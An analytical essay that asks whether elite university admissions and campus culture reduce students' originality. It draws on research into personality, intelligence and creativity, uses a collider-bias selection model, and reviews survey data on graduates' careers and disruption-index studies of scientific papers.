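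Feist also had to sort many older personality scales into the five modern traits. Poropat later warned about this method in studies of academic performance, where it gave markedly different estimates from questionnaires designed to measure the five traits. The sorting matters especially for conscientiousness, because psychologists usually define it to include following rules as well as planning, persistence and hard work. Someone who ignores the accepted method but works on her own until midnight would get a middling score. The creative people in Feist's review were rather like her, driven and ambitious but also unconventional.

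Newer research is more favourable to conscientiousness. *Different personality factors drive work and non-work creativity* (2023) reports that employees whose supervisors rated them as creative tended to be conscientious, extraverted and open. People who described themselves as creative outside work were more open, but not more conscientious. Perhaps creative work in a company requires people to finish things, or perhaps supervisors, like some teachers, see creativity in people they find reliable.

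Another group of researchers combined 91 papers, covering 32,786 people, on innovation behaviour, by which they mean everything involved in having new ideas and putting them into practice. Conscientiousness again correlated positively with innovation, as did openness. Diligent people can score well on this measure by carrying ideas out as well as by having them, which suits a definition of originality that includes usefulness. The measure is less good for finding out who thinks of the ideas.

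People's beliefs about their own creativity show a similar pattern. In a 2016 meta-analysis by Maciej Karwowski and Izabela Lebuda, these beliefs correlated at 0.47 with openness and 0.13 with conscientiousness. Both figures need discounting. Openness questionnaires ask people whether they are imaginative, so people who think of themselves as creative will score highly on both openness and creative self-belief. Self-assessments can also be wrong. When researchers asked 78 fourth-grade children how creative they were in four areas, the children's answers did not match experts' judgments of their work.

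### Are clever people more original?

Intelligence is easier to measure than originality. Most research comparing the two relies on tests of divergent thinking, which means generating many different possibilities. In a typical test, people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for a brick, and examiners count the answers and judge how varied and rare they are. Ordinary exams mostly test convergent thinking, which means working towards one accepted answer.

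Kyung Hee Kim's 2005 meta-analysis found a small positive correlation between intelligence and creativity test scores. A 2017 meta-analysis by Aleksandra Gajda, Maciej Karwowski and Ronald Beghetto also found a small positive correlation between creativity and academic achievement. It was stronger for standardised test scores than for grades, as we would expect if diligence helps with grades but does little for creativity. Even so, students with better grades were on average slightly more creative by these measures, which is the opposite of what the critics' argument predicts.

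Listing uses for a brick is a poor measure of scientific originality. It rewards people who produce many answers quickly. They don't have to check whether the uses would work, or abandon a favourite idea after months of work because an experiment contradicts it. Scientists also have to know which ideas their field has already tried, which takes years of study. A clever person's advantage in research could therefore be larger than the tests suggest. It could also be smaller, since both kinds of test reward people who are quick and good with words.

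Long-term studies avoid this problem by looking at what people go on to produce. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s, used the SAT to find exceptionally able children before the age of 13. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) described 320 of the most able, whose estimated IQs averaged more than 180. Ninety-five percent had accelerated their education, for example by skipping grades or starting college early, and they strongly preferred to learn at their own speed. They seem unlikely to have patiently done a dozen activities to please an admissions officer, though most were presumably willing to work.

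In later research by the same group, the participants were all in roughly the top 1 percent for mathematical ability, but those with higher scores at 12 went on to earn more patents and publish more scientific papers. This was true even among people with the same level of degree. The result counts against an old theory that intelligence stops mattering for creativity above an IQ of about 120. Patents are a fairly good measure of originality, because an invention has to be new and useful to qualify. The number of papers is a weaker measure, since someone can publish many unoriginal ones.

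The researchers also compared the top scorers with 586 people who had been students at leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. By their mid-thirties, both groups had done about equally well in their careers, even though the top scorers were identified by an exam at the age of 12 and professors chose the graduate students ten years later, with far more information. But success included getting a university post, which doesn't necessarily require an original mind.

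The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé ran a similar test on contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for secondary-school students. Those who scored more points later published more mathematics, and other mathematicians cited their work more often. The critics would expect the contest to favour people who are good at set tasks and bad at finding their own, because its problems, though very hard, have answers the examiners already know. High scorers may have gone to better universities and had better supervisors, which would explain part of the difference in their later work. Opportunity clearly mattered, because contestants from poorer countries later produced less than those from rich countries with the same scores.

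Another American competition, the Westinghouse Science Talent Search, chose 40 teenage finalists a year for their original research projects in science or mathematics. According to Subotnik and Arnold, after about fifty years former finalists had won five Nobel Prizes and two Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics. That is five Nobel laureates among about 2,000 finalists, compared with none among Terman's 1,500 children with high IQs. The comparison is rough, because many of Terman's children had no interest in science, and girls growing up in the 1920s had little chance of a scientific career. But it suggests that selectors can learn something from an original project that they can't learn from an IQ score.

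### Why selected groups mislead

Many of these studies are also weaker because they look only at people whom someone has already selected. If everyone in a group is highly intelligent, the remaining differences in intelligence are small and can't explain much. Suppose the correlation between ability and originality is 0.3 in the whole population. Among people chosen for their ability, whose ability scores are half as spread out, it would fall to about 0.16. A professor who sees only such students might reasonably conclude that intelligence has little to do with originality. The differences among the precocious children are more impressive because they appeared within a very narrow range of ability.

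Selection can also create a link between diligence and originality that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose that of 400 applicants to a university, 100 are diligent and original, 100 are only diligent, 100 are only original and 100 are neither. The two traits are unrelated among these applicants. If the university rejects only those with neither trait, half of its diligent students are original, but so are all of its other students, because they could not have got in otherwise. Anyone teaching there would notice that the less diligent students were more original, and might well wrongly conclude that diligence reduces originality.

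Real admissions officers don't follow such a simple rule, and at Harvard poor grades usually ruled an applicant out. But a student who gets in despite patchy work probably has other strengths, and the same is true of an architect who becomes famous after doing mediocre work at college. This effect could partly explain both Deresiewicz's impressions of Yale and MacKinnon's B-average architects. Researchers could avoid it by studying people before anyone has selected them, but they can rarely do that and also wait thirty years to see who produces something original.

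### How large are the links?

The correlation between ability and originality seems most likely to be between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3, about 60 of every 100 people in the cleverer half of the population would also be in the more original half. The creativity tests suggest the lower end of that range, while the evidence from patents and the olympiad suggests that the link may be somewhat stronger in technical fields. The correlation is very unlikely to be negative, so selecting clever students should also select slightly for originality.

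The correlation between conscientiousness and originality is probably close to zero, somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, between 47 and 53 of every 100 people in the more conscientious half of the population would also be in the more original half. The sign is uncertain because Feist's review and the newer studies of creative work point in opposite directions. It may also vary by field, with diligence helping scientists more than painters. A correlation in this range would rule out the critics' stronger claim that dutiful students are much less original than others.

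The argument that admissions select against originality would be stronger if it relied only on conformity and not on diligence. Creative people in Feist's review were less conventional than others, and some teachers evidently fail to recognise originality in pupils who misbehave. A university might therefore lose original students by rewarding agreement with adults, though not by rewarding hard work. Hardly any of these studies measured conformity separately from conscientiousness, so the size of that loss is unknown.

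## How far could an admissions filter thin out original people?

Selecting for ability should slightly raise the share of original people, and selecting for diligence may slightly lower it. Universities select for both, so working out the net effect takes some arithmetic.

Imagine a million people of the same age. A group of elite universities admits the top 1 percent, or 10,000 people, on an index that weights ability and conscientiousness equally. Assume that both traits follow a bell curve and are uncorrelated with each other. *Predicting School Grades* supports the second assumption, citing a recent meta-analysis that found no overall correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose also that originality correlates at 0.25 with ability and −0.10 with conscientiousness. These two figures are illustrative. Both fall within the ranges that research on creative people supports,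 but the figure for conscientiousness is at the end of its range that most favors the critics.

The natural unit here is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people spread around the average. About 2.3 percent of people are more than two standard deviations above average on any trait that follows a bell curve. On an IQ test, that means a score above 130.

The index is (ability + conscientiousness) ÷ √2, because the sum of two unrelated standardized traits has a standard deviation of √2. Its correlation with originality is (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ √2, or about 0.106. People in the top 1 percent of a bell curve average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the admitted students' average originality is 2.67 × 0.106 = 0.28 standard deviations above the population average.

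That advantage is small, equivalent to about four IQ points. About 61 percent of admitted students are more original than the average person. About 4.2 percent are more than two standard deviations above average in originality, compared with 2.3 percent of the population.

In this model, selecting for diligence makes the admitted students less original, though they are still more original than the general public. If the universities had admitted people on ability alone, their students would have been 0.67 standard deviations above average in originality. Selecting for diligence as well removes more than half of that gain.

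An admissions filter would select against originality only if it weighted conscientiousness much more heavily than ability. If ability has weight *a* and conscientiousness has weight *c*, this happens when 0.25*a* − 0.10*c* is negative, which requires *c* to be more than 2.5 times *a*. Real admissions probably fall far below that ratio, because school marks reflect conscientiousness and intelligence about equally, and admission tests mostly reflect ability.

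### Equally able people

The critics' case is stronger if we compare admitted students with equally able people who didn't get in. The table shows how many people are more than two standard deviations above average in ability ("very able") and how many of those are also more than two above average in originality ("highly original").

| | Admitted | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 990,000 |
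| Very able | about 4,350 | about 18,400 |
| Very able and highly original | about 270 | about 1,410 |
| Highly original, as a share of the very able | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| Very able and highly original, as a share of the whole group | 2.7% | 0.14% |

Very able people whom the universities rejected are somewhat more likely to be highly original than those they admitted. The table understates this difference, because the very able people who got in are abler on average than those who didn't (2.55 standard deviations above the mean, against 2.33). Among people exactly two standard deviations above average in ability, 4.1 percent of those admitted are highly original, compared with 6.3 percent of those rejected. At that level of ability, only people at least 1.29 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness get in, and in this model such people are slightly less original.

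This gap comes entirely from the assumed correlation of −0.10 between diligence and originality. If the correlation is zero, equally able people are equally original on average, whether or not they were admitted. If it is +0.10, which is also consistent with the evidence, the admitted students are more original.

### Most of them are outside

By the rates in the last row of the table, students at elite universities are about 19 times as likely as other people to be both very able and highly original. But about 84 percent of the people who pass both marks are outside those universities, because there are 99 times as many people outside as inside.

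The same pattern is well documented in sport. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1 percent of young athletes reach an international junior championship, and that their odds of later competing at a senior one are about 49 times as high as everyone else's. Yet more than 70 percent of senior internationals never reached a junior championship. A coach who knew only the 70 percent figure might wrongly conclude that junior championships are useless for finding talent.

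So a critic can be right that original people are rarer among elite students than among equally able people elsewhere, but wrong to conclude that elite universities are a worse place to look for people who are both able and original. A recruiter who approached people at random would find one person who passed both marks in every 37 students at the elite universities, but only one in every 700 people elsewhere. If she could first pick out the very able people in both groups, she would find one in 16 at the elite universities and one in 13 elsewhere. In this model, the universities help her mainly by identifying ability, and their advantage disappears if she has another easy way to do that. The cost of searching elsewhere is a separate question.

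### Why diligence looks bad from inside

Someone teaching at these imaginary universities would get the false impression that conscientious people tend to be less able. To get in, a student's ability and conscientiousness, each measured in standard deviations above average, must add up to at least 3.29. A student who scores 1 for ability therefore needs at least 2.29 for conscientiousness, while one who scores 3 for ability needs only 0.29. The two traits are unrelated in the population, but among admitted students they have a correlation of −0.82.

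This is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient without one disease must be in hospital for some other reason, so among patients, having one disease can seem to make an unrelated one less likely. Statisticians also call it collider bias, because two causes (here ability and diligence) "collide" in a single outcome, admission. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that researchers often expect selection to distort averages but not the links between traits.

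Selection also makes diligent students seem less original, as in the earlier example of the 400 applicants. The correlation between conscientiousness and originality is −0.10 in the population but −0.23 among admitted students. If it were zero in the population, it would still be about −0.15 among admitted students, because the most diligent of them tend to be less able, and ability is correlated with originality.

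Admissions can create such a pattern even without a trade-off within each person. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper mainly about quantum physics, gives the example of an "Ivy College" that admits people for academic or athletic excellence without requiring both. Its athletes have worse grades than its other students. But a particular athlete would not have had better grades if she had been less athletic, because then the college wouldn't have admitted her.

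Psychologists have proposed that intelligence and diligence trade off because less clever people learn to be organised to compensate, while clever people never need to. *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* describes some evidence for this theory, but also research suggesting that the two traits are unrelated or positively related in the population and appear negatively related only in selected samples.

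The effect can appear even when a university rejects few applicants. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) simulated ten million applicants and admitted the top 10 percent on the sum of their test scores, grades, letters and personal statements. In one version the test scores were random numbers. Among the admitted students, those with higher scores had otherwise weaker applications and were less likely to finish their degrees. Higher scores still went with lower completion rates when the simulated university rejected only 5 percent of applicants. The paper also notes that height did not predict success among 540 National Basketball Association players in 2018. Being tall helps people get into the league, so shorter players get in only if they are exceptionally good at something else.

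The paradox is strong in my model even though its universities have no upper limit, because few people exceed such a high admissions threshold by much. *The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything*, an online essay, suggests that the lack of an upper limit makes the pattern weaker at Harvard, MIT and Oxford. It simulates a school that divides pupils into six sets by their results, and finds that clever pupils look lazier within each set. The pattern is weaker in the top set because no higher set takes away the pupils who are both brilliant and hard-working.

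Real admissions should produce a weaker effect, since sport, family connections and luck also count. If factors unrelated to ability, diligence and originality mattered as much as the whole index, the correlation between ability and diligence among admitted students would weaken from −0.82 to about −0.29. Their advantage in originality would also fall, from 0.28 to 0.20 standard deviations.

### A dispute about late developers

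Berkson's paradox is also central to an argument about how exceptional people develop. Güllich and colleagues report that among the best adult performers, those at the very top had often done worse when young than those just below them. At age 14, the 15 chess players who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 were rated on average 62 points lower than nine players who ranked fourth to tenth. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. If this pattern is causal, it would support the critics, because selecting young people for early success would work against the highest achievement.

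Several people suspect that selection produced the negative link between early and adult performance among the elite. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asks whether the researchers conditioned on a collider, and points out that short players do well in professional basketball. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that the link is positive in the population and reverses when we look only at the elite.

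Güllich and colleagues reject two other statistical explanations, a narrow range of performance and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme, because neither would produce a negative link. Collider bias can produce one, but only if early success itself helps people join or stay in the elite, for example by earning them funding or a place in a national squad. If people joined purely because of their adult performance, the better adults would still have been better juniors on average. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics to show that selection can create false trade-offs, depending on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. The negative link is therefore weak evidence against choosing people for early success.

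### Which assumptions matter

The sizes of the correlations affect the result, but not enough to support the claim that selecting for ability and conscientiousness reduces originality. If originality has a correlation of 0.2 with ability and −0.1 with conscientiousness, the admitted students are 0.19 standard deviations more original than average. If the correlations are 0.3 and 0.1, they are 0.75 standard deviations above average. If the correlation with ability is 0.25, weighting the two traits equally makes the students less original than the population only if the correlation with conscientiousness is below −0.25.

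Leaving out conformity matters more. Suppose universities also reward agreement with adults as much as they reward ability or conscientiousness, and that it is unrelated to both. The filter then selects against originality if the correlation between conformity and originality is below −0.15. At −0.30, the admitted students would be 0.23 standard deviations less original than average. This is the critics' best argument, and a correlation of that size is plausible. But they would also have to show that conformity carries that much weight in admissions, and the Harvard records suggest that officers wanted distinction as well as good behaviour.

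The bell-curve assumption matters most when estimating the number of exceptional people, because small errors in a curve's shape can make a large difference far from its centre. In the model, admitted students are 1.9 times as likely as the average person to be two standard deviations above average in originality, and 2.3 times as likely to be three above. If technical work also required a minimum level of ability, people both original and able enough to do it would be more concentrated at elite universities than these figures imply.

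The model also assumes that everyone applies, but Hoxby and Avery (2012), in *The Missing "One-Offs"*, found that the vast majority of very high-achieving students from low-income families do not apply to any selective college. Their study covered everyone in the high school class of 2008 with test scores in the top tenth and grades of at least A−, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Hidden Supply of High-Achieving, Low Income Students* (2013). Even among students with scores at the 99th percentile, those from rich families attend the most prestigious private colleges at far higher rates than others, according to Opportunity Insights (2023), a research group based at Harvard.

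This leaves many able people outside elite universities, but it needn't make the admitted students much less original. If a random half of the population never applied and the universities filled the same 10,000 places from the other half, their students' average originality would fall only from 0.28 to 0.26 standard deviations above the mean.

If highly original people were half as likely to apply as others with the same ability and diligence, their share of admitted students would fall from 4.2 percent to about 2.2 percent, roughly their share of the population. Deresiewicz's guess that independent-minded students end up at less prestigious colleges is partly a guess about who applies, and he gives no figures for it.

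## Do elite universities make their students more cautious?

Deresiewicz blamed admissions, but he also suspected that elite universities train their students to be cautious. If they do, even the most original students in the country could become timid by the time they graduate.

### Learning what to want

The sociologists Binder, Davis and Bloom (2016) looked for such an effect in *Career Funneling* by asking students and recent graduates how they had chosen their careers. In 2013 and 2014 they interviewed 56 people, 29 from Stanford and 27 from Harvard, of whom 39 were still students and 17 had graduated within the previous three years. The interviews lasted one to two hours and covered people's ambitions, how those had changed at university, and which jobs they thought had high or low status.

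Most of the 56 had arrived with great ambitions and little idea of what jobs existed. Only two, both children of Wall Street employees, knew anything about finance, and none knew what consulting was. One Harvard student thought a career in finance meant being a bank teller.

Every autumn, banks and consulting firms held receptions and information sessions on campus, and paid the careers offices for access to students. Many students had spent their lives winning competitions, and recruitment gave them another. A Harvard graduate who had meant to work in government described a "stampede" to apply, which he joined for fear of missing out. As their cleverest friends applied, students began to treat an offer as proof of how they ranked. They also began to look down on employers that did not recruit on campus. One Stanford graduate cared deeply about education but gave up her plan to train as a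 teacher because of a feeling that "You can't just be a teacher after graduating from Stanford".

Harvard students leaned towards careers in finance and consulting, while Stanford students, who live next to Silicon Valley, leaned towards technology. This suggests that students respond to the employers around them, although teenagers who already like computers may also be more likely to choose Stanford.

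Binder and colleagues found their first interviewees through clubs for students interested in business, finance, consulting and law, then looked more widely. More than half of the final sample were considering finance or consulting. The researchers think recruiting through clubs caused little bias because nearly all students at these universities belong to some organisation, but investment clubs and choirs attract different people. They also interviewed nobody from less selective universities, where students may copy their friends just as much.

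The interviews are good evidence that students learn which jobs to want, but weaker evidence that they become more cautious. A student may arrive wanting whatever job her classmates most admire and later learn that it is consulting, without becoming any more conformist. A few interviewees did describe students growing more fearful. One Stanford student said that people arrive wanting to change the world and leave wanting to work at McKinsey, a consulting firm, because they get scared and worry about security. Another said that engineers who had dreamed of founding companies came to prefer established ones after seeing how precarious start-ups were. That change could reflect timidity or a sensible response to better information.

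### Plans on arrival and at graduation

Surveys by Harvard's student newspaper cover many more people. According to Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete (2026), in *The Graduating Class of 2026*, 62 percent of the seniors who responded were going straight into work. Of those, nearly a fifth were entering finance, 17 percent consulting and 15 percent technology. The survey drew 680 responses, a rate of 40 percent. The newspaper did not adjust the results for differences between those who answered and those who did not, according to Robinson, Kettles and colleagues (2026), in *The Graduating Class of 2026*.

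About half of the seniors starting work were therefore entering three industries. The proportion was similar at Duke, another selective private university. Duke's *Outcome Data Text Version* gives 21 percent for technology and 15 percent each for finance and consulting in the class of 2022. Princeton's seniors seem to have had more varied plans. The Daily Princetonian's *After Princeton* (2026) lists graduate school or academia as the most common plan, at 17.8 percent, followed by engineering at 10.1 percent and finance and medicine at 9.2 percent each.

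The best comparison for plans on arrival is with Harvard's class of 2027, which entered a year after the class of 2026. Jones and Orakwue report in *Meet the Class of 2027* what those students expected to do immediately after graduation. Their percentages are shares of all respondents, while the senior figures for each industry cover only those starting work. The table multiplies the senior industry figures by 0.62 to put both on the same basis.

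| Immediate plan | First-years, class of 2027 | Seniors, class of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 9.4% | about 12% |
| Consulting | 4% | about 11% |
| Technology | about 6% | about 9% |
| Professional school, such as law or medicine | 28.2% | 6% |
| Academia or graduate school | 12.4% | 12% |

The share planning to enter the three industries rises from about 19 percent of first-years to 32 percent of seniors, and consulting accounts for about half of the increase. This fits the interviews, in which nobody had heard of consulting before university. But the largest change is the fall in the share going directly to professional school. Medicine and law are also safe careers, and if we count professional school along with the three industries, about 48 percent of first-years had safe plans, compared with 38 percent of seniors.

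Many of those seniors have probably postponed professional school rather than given it up, since health care was the field in which they most often hoped to be working ten years later. Harvard first-years and seniors also have similar long-term hopes for other fields. Among the first-years, 6.4 percent hoped to be in finance after ten years and 1.2 percent in consulting. The Harvard Crimson found that 8 percent of seniors in the class of 2025 hoped to be in finance and under 1 percent in consulting. Academia attracted almost 12 percent of the first-years and more than 15 percent of the 2026 seniors. These are different groups of students, and those who hope to become professors may not manage it. Still, if university had made students give up their more ambitious goals, we would expect to see that in these answers.

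Students may also conform in their opinions. Harvard students lean strongly to the left, so those who absorbed the views around them should have moved left too. Kettles and Trapanick (2026), in *The Graduating Class of 2026*, found that the seniors as a whole had not become more progressive at Harvard. Some convergence is still possible, because left-wing students may have moved towards the centre while conservative ones moved left. But the finding doesn't support the idea that Harvard pushes everyone towards the majority view.

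### What would show that the university is responsible?

Seniors are almost four years older than first-years, and people of that age change wherever they are. To isolate the effect of an elite university, researchers would need to compare students who attended one with similar applicants who were narrowly rejected. Ideally, they would measure both groups' willingness to take risks, openness and readiness to disagree with a majority before admission and four years later.

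Zimmerman (2019), in *Elite Colleges and Upward Mobility to Top Jobs and Top Incomes*, compared applicants just above and just below the admission cut-offs for elite business-focused degree programmes in Chile. The two groups were nearly identical, but admission raised the number of leadership positions students later held by 44 percent. Zimmerman studied jobs and incomes, but a similar comparison could show whether admission makes people more cautious.

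American universities with holistic admissions have no such cut-off, so Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, used waiting lists at the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight members of the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). These colleges put about a tenth of applicants on a waiting list and eventually admitted 3.3 percent of those. They often chose for reasons that have little to do with a student's prospects, such as needing another musician for the orchestra. The students a college took from its list were no more likely to have been admitted by other Ivy-Plus colleges than those it turned down, which suggests that the two groups were about equally strong.

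An earlier version of *Diversifying Society's Leaders* estimated that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a leading public university raised a student's chance of working at a "prestigious" firm at about age 25 from 8.0 percent to 24.5 percent. The published version (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) finds that the chance almost triples. So elite graduates are concentrated at certain employers largely because of where they studied, and not only because of their talents.

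However, the economists define a prestigious firm as one that employs unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates for what it pays. This includes hospitals and universities as well as consulting and law firms, so a graduate who spends her first two years running strange experiments in an MIT laboratory could count as working at a prestigious firm. We also can't tell how much of the effect comes from students' preferences. Consulting firms recruit at Harvard but may never recruit at the public university that a rejected applicant attends, so two equally cautious people could end up in different jobs.

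### Debt, parents, deadlines and pay

Debt explains little about career choices at the richest universities, although it forces many graduates to take the best-paid job they can find. Princeton University reports that 89 percent of its recent seniors graduated without debt. A student columnist in The Harvard Crimson calculated from the newspaper's survey data that about 60 percent of people in every income bracket "sell out" by choosing careers such as finance and technology. If financial need were the main cause, the rate should be higher among poorer students.

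Financial need may still affect which of these careers students choose. In the 2026 survey, more than 40 percent of respondents with family incomes under $40,000 were entering technology, compared with 6 to 17 percent of those from richer families. Among first-years in the class of 2028, The Harvard Crimson (2024) found that the poorest students were the most likely to want to work in consulting and the least likely to plan on a professional degree, which often requires years of extra fees.

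There is less evidence on family expectations. Eighty percent of the class of 2027 told the newspaper that they were their own greatest source of pressure, and only 8.2 percent named their parents or family. This doesn't rule out parental influence, because teenagers who have absorbed their parents' ambitions may experience them as their own. But if the students had never heard of consulting, few of their parents can have been pushing them towards it.

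The timing of job offers probably matters more. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Earlier Start in Finance, Consulting Puts Pressure on Job-Hunting Undergrads*, some Princeton students start looking for work in the autumn of their second year, before most have chosen a major. One student interviewed from May to October and signed with Bain, a consulting firm, almost a year before his internship began. Internships in the summer after the third year are the most direct route to a permanent job in finance and consulting. A student who wants to see what else is available must turn down a definite offer before most other employers have advertised, so even someone with an ordinary attitude to risk might accept.

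Some students take the early offer as insurance. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Facing a Job Market Shaped by AI, Seniors Reevaluate Their Paths* reports that 16 percent of responding graduates in the class of 2024 chose finance, many of them as a precaution rather than an aspiration. This is a kind of caution, but a bad job market can produce it as easily as a timid personality can. In Harvard's 2026 survey, 57 percent of seniors thought it was a bad time to start work, and about one in five had changed their career plans because of advances in AI.

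About 92 percent of the 2026 seniors entering finance and 86 percent of those entering consulting expected to earn more than $90,000 in their first year. More than half of the students entering these two fields gave salary or prestige as their main reason, compared with 13 percent of other graduates. Because the newspaper reports salary and prestige together, we can't tell how many would have accepted the same pay from a less prestigious employer.

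Prestige evidently matters apart from pay, because it can also draw students to badly paid work. The Harvard columnist notes that 18 percent of the university's 2011 graduates applied to Teach For America, a selective programme that sends new graduates to teach in poor schools. Stanford students may have thought they couldn't "just" be teachers, but they might have felt differently about a teaching job that was hard to get.

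The supply of jobs also has a large effect on students' career choices. Bhayani's *Surveying the Class* reported at the time that after the 2008 financial crash, the share of job-seeking Harvard seniors entering finance and consulting fell by half in a single year, to about a fifth. More went into education and health. The shift happened because banks had stopped hiring, not because Harvard had started admitting or producing braver students.

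### Safe jobs and original ideas

Even if students became more cautious about their careers, they might not become less original. T. S. Eliot worked at Lloyds Bank when he published *The Waste Land*, and Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he published the special theory of relativity. A secure salary can make it easier to pursue an idea that nobody will pay for. Someone may also take a consulting job because she has not yet found a problem she cares about, so her choice is weak evidence of how she will think when she finds one.

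People can also take risks without being original. A Stanford student who founds a start-up takes a financial risk, but may have copied both the decision and the product from friends. To learn whether university makes students less original, researchers would have to look at the students' ideas, because first jobs are a poor measure of originality.

An intellectual risk is also a career risk when an idea takes years to develop. A young researcher with an unusual approach may have nothing to publish for a long time, and could end up with neither a result nor a job. As Deresiewicz acknowledged, family money would cushion such a failure. Sixty-four percent of Harvard's 2026 seniors expected some financial support from their parents after graduation, and 20 percent expected a substantial amount. So elite universities have many students who could afford to try something unlikely to work.

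Few of the richest students seem to use their money to take intellectual risks. Seniors with family incomes above $500,000 were more likely than those in any other bracket to enter finance. Those with family incomes between $40,000 and $80,000 were the most likely to continue straight to graduate or professional school. Wealth makes intellectual risks easier to take, but only for people who want to take them, and those who grow up rich may also think a successful life requires a lot of money.

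### When to approach students

Approaching students early finds bolder people only if university makes them more cautious. The evidence suggests that university affects which jobs students want and get, but it is much less certain whether it also changes their attitude to risk. Recruiters have a reason to start early either way, because by the third year some of the students they want will have signed with a bank or a consulting firm. At Princeton, that means making contact in the first year or at the start of the second.

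Recruiters could also try again later. One Harvard student told Binder and colleagues that his classmates often planned to spend two or three years at McKinsey while they worked out what to do with their lives. Hardly any seniors hope to be in consulting ten years after graduation, so many who go into it may be open to another offer at about 25, when they also have some savings.

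## Do scientists from elite institutions do less original work?

If elite universities pick or produce conventional people, those people should go on to make less original discoveries. Scientists leave a long public record of papers, and researchers have scored millions of them for originality. The scores are crude, but they come closer to measuring people's ideas than their first jobs do.

### Scoring a paper

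One way to measure a paper's novelty is to check whether it cites journals that are rarely cited together. A sociologist who cites the American Sociological Review will probably also cite the American Journal of Sociology, but not Physical Review Letters. For each pair of journals, researchers count how often it occurs, subtract the average count when the reference lists are randomly shuffled, and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. A low score means the pair is unusual, and a paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs score very low.

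Some very original work fails this test. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of the modern computer. It would score as conventional because its seven references were to Gödel, Church, Hilbert and other authors whom any young logician would have cited.

Another measure, the disruption index, looks at what later authors do with a paper. It uses three counts: later papers that cite the paper but none of its references (*i*), those that cite both (*j*), and those that cite only the references (*k*). The index is

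D = (*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Suppose a chemist publishes a paper on a new method. Of ten later papers, six cite it without the older work it built on, two cite both, and two cite only the older work. The paper's disruption index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that later papers cited the new paper but never its sources, while −1 means that they always cited both. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) compare a high score to light bulbs replacing candles. They found that the score depends mainly on whether a paper displaces its most cited reference.

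The index matches expert judgments of famous papers fairly well. Li and colleagues used a survey in which 20 researchers named papers that broke with earlier work and papers that merely developed it. The disruptive papers had an average score of 0.21, which is in the top 1 percent of all papers, and the developing papers averaged −0.011. In a random pair with one paper of each kind, the disruptive paper has the higher score about 83 percent of the time.

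The two measures tend to give conflicting results. Across 41 million papers, Li and colleagues found that those with unusual combinations of references were less disruptive on average. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) instead used the text to measure how far a paper's content was from all earlier work, and found that novel papers were more disruptive. Scientists can therefore look original or conventional depending on the measure used.

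### What the disruption index gets wrong

The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the index records only citation habits. They point out that a paper can get a high score from just three later papers. If two cite it without its references and one cites it with them, it scores 0.33, higher than the average for the breakthroughs that experts named.

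Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed data from a study in Science that had linked older scientists to less disruptive work. Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 and 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent. The ten most "disruptive" countries published an average of 1,836 papers each, compared with 27,196 for the ten least disruptive. They suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded systems cite differently, perhaps replacing internationally known references with local ones.

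Less prestigious universities are also on the edge of the scientific world, so their papers could get high scores for the same reason. *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption* (2023) found that the most-cited papers of recent decades tend to be less disruptive, so scientists whose work attracts more attention may look less original regardless of their ideas. Scores also depend on when a paper came out and how large its field was. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists many studies in which older papers score higher, including a study of 90 million papers in which the disruptive share fell from about 49 to 13 percent as fields grew.

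### Do prestigious scientists score lower?

The evidence that best fits the critics' view concerns prestigious individuals. *The golden cage of science* (Zhang, Bi and Zhou, 2026) examined 5.3 million journal articles published between 1990 and 2010. It measured each author's prestige by the H-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each. It focused on the first author, who usually does most of the research, and the last, who usually supervises it. When both were in the bottom 30 percent for prestige, the average disruption score was 0.0148 and the median paper had 9 citations. When both were in the top 5 percent, the average score was −0.0031 and the median was 48 citations.

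The difference in disruption is larger than it looks on a scale from −1 to 1, because about 30 percent of papers score within 0.001 of zero. It is still weak evidence about elite universities. The H-index measures how many citations a scientist already has, wherever she works, and it rises with age. Famous authors also attract the kind of attention that goes with low disruption scores.

By contrast, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) found that doctoral students with late-career advisers scored 0.006 higher for disruption than those with early-career advisers, although the latter did better on publications and citations. Prestige may also make it easier to take risks. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study in which competitive grants were associated with more novel projects among high-status scientists but less novel projects among low-status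 scientists. This fits Deresiewicz's remark that failure has less serious consequences for elite students.

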